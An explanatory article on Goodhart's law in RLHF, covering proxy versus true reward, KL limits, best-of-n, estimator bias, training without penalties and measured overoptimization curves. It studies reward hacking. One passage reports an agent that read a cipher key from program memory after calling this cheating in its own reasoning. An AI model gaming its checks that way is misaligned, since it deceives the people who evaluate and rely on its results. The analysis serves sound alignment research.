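# Goodhart effects under limited optimization: measured curves and formal bounds

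## Proxy reward, true reward and limited optimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start optimizing it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In AI training, the measure is usually a score that a computer can calculate easily, used as a proxy for something much harder to observe, such as how helpful an answer is. Raising the score a little usually improves the answers, but raising it a lot may make them worse. Limited optimization refers to methods that deliberately stop partway, raising the score while keeping the system's behavior fairly close to where it began.

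A company that wants its chatbot to give better answers can ask people to compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. It then uses these choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, it tunes the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

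Suppose the raters are biased toward long answers. They may well be, because a longer answer can look more helpful, as Bista notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the job better, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form.

The weakness gets into the score by a simple route. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

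P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices has to score the longer answer one point higher. This length bonus is the example from here on.

### True reward, proxy reward and error

The notation follows *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). True reward, V, is how good an answer is by the standard people care about. Proxy reward, U, is the number the company optimizes, here the reward model's score. The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. Two equally good answers have the same V, but X is one point larger for the longer one.

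The split between V and X is partly a matter of judgment. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes more words. Some of the bonus for length may therefore belong in V. The split can't be determined from the reward model's output, which is only the sum of V and X.

This makes V hard to study. To track true reward during optimization, a researcher would need fresh human judgments at every stage, and a great many of them, since the differences are often small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the score of one large reward model, called the gold reward, as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. The researchers then optimize against the proxy and can measure the gold score at any stage.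 The gold model has flaws too, and the experiment does not measure any gap between its score and what people actually want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### How far a policy has moved

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs: for each question, how likely the chatbot is to give each possible answer. The reference policy, π₀, is the one from which optimization starts, usually the chatbot just before this round of tuning. Researchers measure the distance between the new policy π and the reference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

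KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all outputs y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference chatbot gives a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and tuning raises the share of long answers to 60%. Long answers are then three times as likely and short ones half as likely, so the KL divergence from the reference is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38 nats. A chatbot that always gives a long answer has a divergence of ln 5, about 1.61 nats, which is the maximum for any policy that only shifts weight toward long answers. If the reference never gave long answers, even a 1% share of them after tuning would make the divergence infinite.

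OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the KL divergence as the amount of optimization and the average of V under the new policy as the result. Although this interpretation has problems, it puts experiments and theorems on a common axis.

### Tilting, best-of-n, penalties and budgets

There are two standard ways to optimize a little. Exponential tilting multiplies the reference probability of every output by exp(λU) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

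π_λ(y) = π₀(y) e^(λU(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(λU(y))

The number λ sets the strength of the tilt. With a one-point bonus for length and λ = ln 6 (about 1.79), the tilt multiplies the weight of long answers by six relative to short ones. The weights 0.2 and 0.8 become 1.2 and 0.8, so long answers make up 60% of the total, the same policy as before. No policy within 0.38 nats of the reference has a higher average proxy reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves the general statement. Average reward is linear in the policy, and the policies within a given divergence form a convex set, so this is a convex optimization problem. Its solution is a tilt with λ chosen to match the allowed divergence. Reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate this tilt.

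Best-of-n involves no training. The system draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the chatbot gives a short answer only if all four draws are short, which happens 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so long answers make up 59%, nearly the same share as under the tilt. When no two answers tie, an answer that outscores a fraction F of the reference policy's output becomes nFⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. For n = 4, the highest-scoring answers become four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. The divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4. Ties are common in the two-outcome example, so the divergence there is lower, about 0.36 nats.

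The company can limit tilting, or the training that approximates it, in two ways. With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average of U minus β times the divergence. With a KL budget, training maximizes the average of U while keeping the divergence at or below a ceiling K. Both lead to a tilted policy. Under the penalty, λ is 1/β, while under the budget, λ is whatever value makes the divergence equal K.

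A fixed penalty coefficient and a fixed divergence budget give different results when the reward model turns out to be worse than expected. With β = 0.56 and a one-point bonus, long answers settle at 60%, as above. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) works out the two-outcome case, where a one-point reward shifts the log-odds by 1/β. Doubling the bonus at the same β doubles that shift, so the odds rise by a factor of 36 instead of six. The share of long answers then reaches 90%, at a divergence of 1.15 nats. A budget of 0.38 nats would have held the share at 60%, however large the bonus.

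In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they adjusted β during training to aim for a target divergence, so the penalty worked somewhat like a divergence budget.

Optimizing a flawed proxy can still raise true reward at first if better answers tend to get higher proxy scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, for small λ, tilting changes the average of any bounded quantity by roughly λ times its covariance with the proxy reward under the reference policy. In the two-outcome example, long and short answers are equally good, so the covariance between true reward V and the proxy is zero, and tilting gains nothing. Real answers also differ in accuracy, relevance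 and clarity, and a decent reward model picks up some of these differences. The better answers among the chatbot's ordinary ones therefore tend to score higher, so the covariance is positive and a small amount of tilting raises V.

The same formula for the derivative holds later in optimization, with the covariance taken under the current tilted policy. True reward stops rising when that covariance reaches zero, which means that among the answers the tuned chatbot now gives, the higher-scoring ones are no better than the rest. If the covariance then turns negative, further optimization raises proxy reward but lowers true reward, which is overoptimization. The company can estimate the covariance at the start from a modest sample of human judgments, but that does not determine the covariance later on.

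### Light and heavy tails

How often extreme errors occur has a good deal of influence on what happens later. A draw from a standard Gaussian exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. If the errors instead follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x above one), that probability is 1 in 1,000. The probability of exceeding 20 is about 3 in 10⁸⁹ for the Gaussian and 1 in 8,000 for the power law.

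The Gaussian is light-tailed and the power law is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. Other distributions are also heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), up to constants, where θ = 2 is Gaussian-like, θ = 1 is exponential, and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed.

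Tails matter because optimization favors high values of the sum V + X, and the tails affect which term makes the sum high. If two independent Gaussian quantities of similar spread have a very large sum, both are typically fairly large, whereas a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value. A fixed one-point bonus for length is about as light-tailed as an error can be. If a reward model very occasionally gave a repetitive, page-long answer a score in the thousands, its error would be much heavier-tailed, and selecting for high scores would favor those answers over good ones. Tilting is also undefined for heavy-tailed proxy rewards, because the factor e^(λU) grows faster than the probabilities shrink, which makes the sum Z infinite. In the worst outcome, which Kwa and colleagues named catastrophic Goodhart, proxy reward grows without limit while true reward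 ends up no better than at the start.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The tails of the error distribution describe the size of errors but not their causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as quality. The top scorer among a hundred answers is probably good, but probably also owes some of its score to a quirk of the reward model. If the score is the sum of true quality V and error X, and these are independent Gaussians with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Every imperfect measure has some shortfall of this kind, but it is fairly benign. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions expected quality still rises with score, so regressional Goodhart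 alone cannot make true reward turn downward.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers might have been better throughout the reward model's training data, but the tuned chatbot then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that typical outputs avoid this problem and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. This is the main argument for keeping a policy near its reference.

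Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts informativeness, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In RLHF, the equivalent would be a policy that manipulates its own scoring. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models strong enough to do it.

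Of these, a KL limit most directly addresses extremal Goodhart, because it keeps the chatbot near the answers on which the reward model was reasonably accurate. It does not fix the reward model itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that optimizing a flawed proxy over a smaller set of policies is still optimizing a flawed proxy, and that the effort might go better into fixing the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the KL penalty.

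Still, whoever tunes the chatbot has to choose β, K or n without seeing V. In experiments, gold reward often rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its reference, but a deployed system has no gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the problem in practical terms by asking how large the budget should be for a given amount of preference data. More broadly, anyone who optimizes a proxy needs to know how far they can push it before true reward starts to fall, and how they can be sure they have stopped in time.

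## Measuring how much optimization has been applied

Limiting optimization requires a measure of how much has been applied. The usual measure is KL divergence from the reference policy, which is easy to calculate for best-of-n but harder to interpret for reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average logarithm of the factor nFⁿ⁻¹ from the previous section, over the answers that best-of-n selects. This equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln F, where F is again the share of the reference policy's output that an answer outscores. For a random answer from the reference policy, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's F is the largest of n such draws, and its logarithm averages −1/n. So:

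KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The divergence grows slowly with the number of samples, n. Gao and colleagues tested up to n = 60,000, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per question.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time, so the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing.

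The discrepancy comes from repeated draws, because duplicate answers add no new options to choose from. If no single answer has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in 100 million, that bound is 0.02 nats. Long free-form answers are usually improbable enough to keep the error small, but multiple-choice answers are not. If the top-scoring answer has a 1% chance under the reference policy, the true divergence levels off at ln 100, about 4.6 nats, as n grows. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate for short answers, based on the reference probability of the selected answer.

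### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

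The chain rule for KL divergence helps explain the difference. If all possible answers are sorted into groups, the total divergence is the divergence between the groups' old and new shares of probability, plus the average divergence inside the groups (*Potential emergence in LLM agents*, 2026). When the answers in each group have the same proxy score, only the first part can change the average proxy reward. Tilting and best-of-n leave the second part at zero, since answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts network weights that affect many answers at once, so it tends to change both parts.

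In the length example, raising the share of long answers from 20% to 60% takes 0.38 nats. If training also leads the chatbot to open every long answer with a phrase that previously opened only one in 1,000 of them, that adds 0.6 × ln 1,000, or 4.1 nats, without increasing the proxy reward.

KL therefore can't show which of two methods has optimized harder. Six nats of best-of-n and six nats of reinforcement learning put different amounts of pressure on the proxy. KL is a much better measure within one method, where Gao and colleagues fit smooth curves of gold reward against it.

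Proxy score is the obvious alternative, since both methods optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score and later peaked at a higher gold score.

Proxy score also has drawbacks as a measure of optimization. Its zero point is arbitrary and its scale varies between reward models, so a limit of two points on one model means little on another without recalibration. Its relation to the gold score also depends on the training setup. In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Proxy score is better for comparing methods against the same reward model, and KL is better for following one method over time, so it makes sense to record both.

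*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* uses a third measure for image generators. It counts how many images the original model must generate for the best of them, as chosen by a perfect judge, to match one image from the trained model. This number is comparable across methods, but it measures the benefit of training rather than the pressure on the proxy, and someone has to judge true quality to calculate it.

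### Tokens, responses and episodes

A KL figure also needs a unit of text, such as a token or a whole response. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the new policy writes. Aouad and colleagues set their budget per response and average it over prompts. Training code often divides by the number of tokens instead, as in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalyst research.

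The two conventions give very different numbers. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats, about the same as best-of-400. An agent's episode can be far longer. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, allows up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per episode. If the agent writes 30,000 of those tokens, the same 0.01 nats per token adds up to 300 nats. Tool output adds nothing to the divergence, because the computer responds to a given command in the same way under either policy. For best-of-n to reach 300 nats, n would need to have 131 digits.

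In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that a per-token limit becomes weaker as outputs get longer. They prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the reward. The bound subtracts an error term proportional to T(T−1) times the square of the largest shift in probability at any token, where T is the maximum number of tokens. Doubling T roughly quadruples this term, so a limit that is strict for a paragraph may be very loose for a day-long agent task.

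### The price of a rare act

Averages can hide a lot. Take an act that the reference policy performs with probability q and the new policy with probability p. If nothing else about the policy changes, the divergence is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]

By the chain rule, this is also the lowest divergence at which any policy can reach p, since other changes can only add to it. If q is one in a million and p is 1%, the first term is 0.01 × ln 10,000, or 0.092, and the second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999), or about −0.010. The total is 0.08 nats. If p is 100%, the second term is zero and the first is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

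| New probability of a one-in-a-million act | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

A small divergence can allow a large increase in the probability of the rare act. Few people would worry about a chatbot that picks the better of two drafts (best-of-2), which has a divergence of 0.19 nats. A policy at less than half that divergence could perform the rare act 10,000 times in a million conversations, compared with about once for the reference policy. The 0.38 nats in the length example would be enough to raise the act's probability to nearly 4%.

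Greater rarity offers little protection, because the optimization needed to make an act more likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Raising an act's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes 0.15 nats, less than twice what it takes from one in a million. Only extreme improbability makes much difference. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by automated search had a reference probability of about e^−1340, and using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats. But that figure is for one exact string of tokens. A harmful kind of act, such as deleting a user's files, covers a huge number of strings, and their combined probability may be high enough that making the act more likely takes few nats.

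The same problem arises across prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 has a divergence of 100 nats and the others have none, the average is 0.1 nats.

A small KL divergence thus shows that the policy's typical behavior has changed little, but it does not rule out a large increase in a rare and serious behavior. Whether training produces such an increase depends on the proxy reward for that behavior. For rewards between 0 and 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* shows that the tilt under a penalty β makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely. Ruling out a 10,000-fold increase with this bound requires a β of at least 0.11. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in current training, which allows an increase of up to about 70 billion times. Some other divergences penalize increases in rare behavior much more heavily.

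### Estimating KL during training

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from responses sampled from the model. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the new policy's. The simplest estimator, K1, is −ln r. Another, K3, is r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative and tends to be less noisy. Both are correct on average. But training also needs the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model to lower the divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct gradient.

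*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the K1 and K3 estimators, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so there is no real penalty whatever the value of β. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss, which gives a biased gradient.

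They then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was often unstable with K1 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. The other two arrangements were stable, and the unbiased one produced models that did better in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that a third estimator, K2, has the opposite properties to K1 when used in the loss. Its value is biased, but its gradient is correct on average if the responses come from the current policy.

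Two training runs with the same β may therefore be restrained to quite different degrees. The estimates also often miss rare acts. An act that occurs in 0.1% of responses is absent from 77% of batches of 256.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models no longer use a KL penalty. These models learn largely from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, part of a course on training language models, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, Skywork OR-1, DAPO and GLM-5 as projects that dropped the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 kept it, and the Kimi K3 report doesn't mention one. These are prominent examples rather than a survey, but Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, also omits the penalty by default for GRPO (β = 0), and the *TRL documentation* describes this as common practice.

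The developers' reasons vary. The *GLM-5* (2026) report says its team removed the penalty term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Learning When to Think* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the exploration a model needs to find new reasoning strategies.

Results differ on how the penalty affects performance. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) measured an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), on writing database queries, using a small penalty that fell to zero during training gave a score about 2 points higher than using no penalty. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but later lost ground and did worse on general benchmarks. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that a small penalty made training collapses less severe for the Tmax agents but lowered the reward,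 so the final recipe has none. These comparisons mostly measure benchmark accuracy and give little information on how far proxy and true reward differ.

Checkers make errors, which weakens the main argument for going without a penalty. That argument, which Lambert broadly accepts, is that a checker determines whether an answer is correct, while a reward model only estimates it. When the *Tmax* team had GPT-5.6 Sol review its first 14,601 training tasks, the model judged that 76% had checks too weak to test fully whether the agent had done the job, and that only 8% had no problems. The team repaired most of the tasks before the main training runs, but its trained agent still sometimes cheated on a benchmark. In one task that required breaking a cipher, the agent read the key from the program's memory after describing this as cheating in its own reasoning. That attempt scored zero, but a weaker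 check might have rewarded it.

### What limits drift instead

Most recipes without a penalty still limit the size of each update. PPO, the algorithm that GRPO builds on, compares the new policy with the recent one that generated the current batch of responses. Once a sampled token's probability has moved by more than about 20% in the direction that training favors, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. GLM-5 uses a similar rule and also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between its training software and its text-generation software.

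Limits of this kind don't limit the total distance from the starting policy. If each update can raise a token's probability by 20%, the token can become 10,000 times as likely in 51 updates, and Tmax runs for 500 steps.

Qi and colleagues also argue that the ratio of new to old probability is a poor guide to how far a policy has moved. Raising a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 exceeds PPO's limit on this ratio, although it shifts less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas lowering a token's probability from 99% to 80% shifts 19 percentage points and stays within the limit. Their alternative, DPPO, blocks updates that shift too much probability, and made training faster and more stable in their tests. Tmax uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1.

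For rare tokens, however, DPPO restrains the policy less than PPO does. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 1% shifts only 0.01 of probability mass, well below Tmax's threshold, so DPPO can allow in one update an increase that PPO would have spread over dozens.

Some teams use KL divergence from a recent policy rather than from the starting one. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) ends each phase of training once the policy has moved a set distance. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards when the researchers removed a penalty of this kind. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning favors those near the original policy. This tendency does not limit how far the policy can move.

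A team can measure how far its model has moved from the starting policy without penalizing that movement. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β set to zero, in which the logged divergence rose and then fluctuated. Logging the divergence requires a copy of the reference model to score the responses. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because a second model would not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. A team short of memory can save checkpoints during training and measure their divergence afterwards.

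## Finding where true reward peaks

Most measurements of where optimization starts to do harm use the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues had already used a sentiment classifier as a mock labeler in 2019, but Gao and colleagues varied the proxy systematically and fitted formulas to the resulting curves.

### A reward model in place of raters

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A chatbot wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of requests, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

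They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the gold score along the way. They set the chatbot's average gold score before optimization to zero, so the curves show gains and losses relative to that starting point. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the gold score for any one question can rise and fall as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had nearly four times the proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

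### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues found that the curves are simplest as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gain in average gold reward, their fits are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends downward later. This β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the policy moves toward answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

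The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolated, but this is weaker evidence because they had chosen that formula after seeing the whole curves.

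Neither formula describes the proxy score well. The score rises roughly in proportion to d, but the researchers could not find a fit that extrapolated reliably. It keeps rising after gold reward starts to fall, so it can't locate the peak on its own.

### From the peak to break-even

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. Since KL is the square of d, the policy has lost its whole gain at four times the KL at the peak.

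For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is where ln d = α/β − 1. The gain returns to zero where ln d = α/β. Since ln d is 1 higher there, d is e (about 2.72) times as large as at the peak, and KL is e² (about 7.4) times as large. Beyond that point, the tuned chatbot is on average worse than the one the company started with.

The constants cancel when KL and the gain in true reward are each divided by their values at the peak. If s is the square root of this relative KL, the gain as a fraction of its peak is s(2 − s) for best-of-n and s(1 − ln s) for reinforcement learning.

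| KL relative to the peak's | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Under both formulas, stopping too early loses less true reward than stopping too late by the same factor in KL. Best-of-n falls 9% short of its maximum gain at half the peak's KL and 17% short at double. If the peak's location is uncertain, it is therefore safer to aim below the best guess.

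In practice, break-even is much easier to reach with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. If best-of-n peaks at n = 16, the gain disappears at about n = 4,200, and if it peaks at n = 100, the gain disappears at about 5 million samples per question, which few people would draw. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at step 200 would lose all its gains by about step 540.

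The reinforcement learning formula is least reliable at small KL, where a cautious developer would want to use it. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. Real gains can't be that steep. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K), or about 1.4σd.

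Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at zero, but this form extrapolated much worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d also gives a finite slope but requires a third constant. The best fits had powers so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

The formula also makes it hard to forecast the peak from early measurements. The peak's KL is e^(2(α/β − 1)), so a small error in the ratio α/β can cause a large error in the forecast. Raising the ratio by 10%, from 3 to 3.3, moves the peak from 55 nats to 99. With best-of-n, the same 10% change would raise the peak's KL by only 21%.

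### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimization before true reward peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fit proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. With α fixed, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. A developer could therefore measure the curve for a few small proxies and estimate the peak for a larger one.

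More feedback also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased.

The 2,000-comparison threshold may not be general. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to cross it, which contradicted some of their other internal results. Using newer models, Aouad and colleagues fit one smooth curve to peak gold rewards from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which suggests that 2,000 is not a universal minimum.

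Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

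A KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but it didn't raise the gold score at a given KL. This suggests that a developer could do equally well by training without a penalty and stopping at the right KL. However, Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

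Collecting fresh feedback partway through optimization and training a new proxy can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy and the same α and β, increases the final gold reward by βd ln k. The formula also implies that the peak moves out to k times the distance, or k² times the KL, and that the peak gain is k times as large. Four rounds would quadruple the gain, which is hard to believe as a general rule. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new proxy is as good as the last. The researchers expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

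### Curves from human raters

Two years before the gold-model experiments, OpenAI researchers saw the same rise and fall with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used PPO with a range of KL penalties to produce policies at different distances from the starting model, including one at about 250 nats. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones the original posters had written.

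Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, people's preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two became negatively correlated, so summaries with higher predicted preference tended to be worse.

Stiennon and colleagues' final policies, which used a later reward model, were 18 nats from the starting model at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. People preferred both models' summaries to the human-written ones. Adjusting the penalty is a fairly coarse way to find the peak, though. In one series of runs, halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats, and a peak could easily lie between those two points.

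The rise and fall also occurs without a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048 against ROUGE, an automatic score of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

They also compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, people judged the summaries about equally good, even though PPO had a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later saw much the same pattern with gold scores, so on this point results from the synthetic setup match human judgment.

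Human ratings are also a proxy. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers rated the summaries highly, possibly because they relied on simple rules of thumb, but the researchers thought much less of them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers closely and checked their judgments against the research team's. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

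Their reward model still had the length bias from the earlier example. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the starting policy π₀, so any policy π is optimal for some reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is the penalty coefficient times ln(π/π₀). Training adjusts the policy until this implicit reward fits people's choices. One might hope that this prevents overoptimization, since there is no separate proxy to exploit.

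In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven KL penalty coefficients. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When the penalty was weak, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

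Part of the reason is that many different policies can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, then under DPO any policy that also gives them equal probability fits these votes perfectly. One such policy gives answer C 90% of the time, even though nobody rated C.

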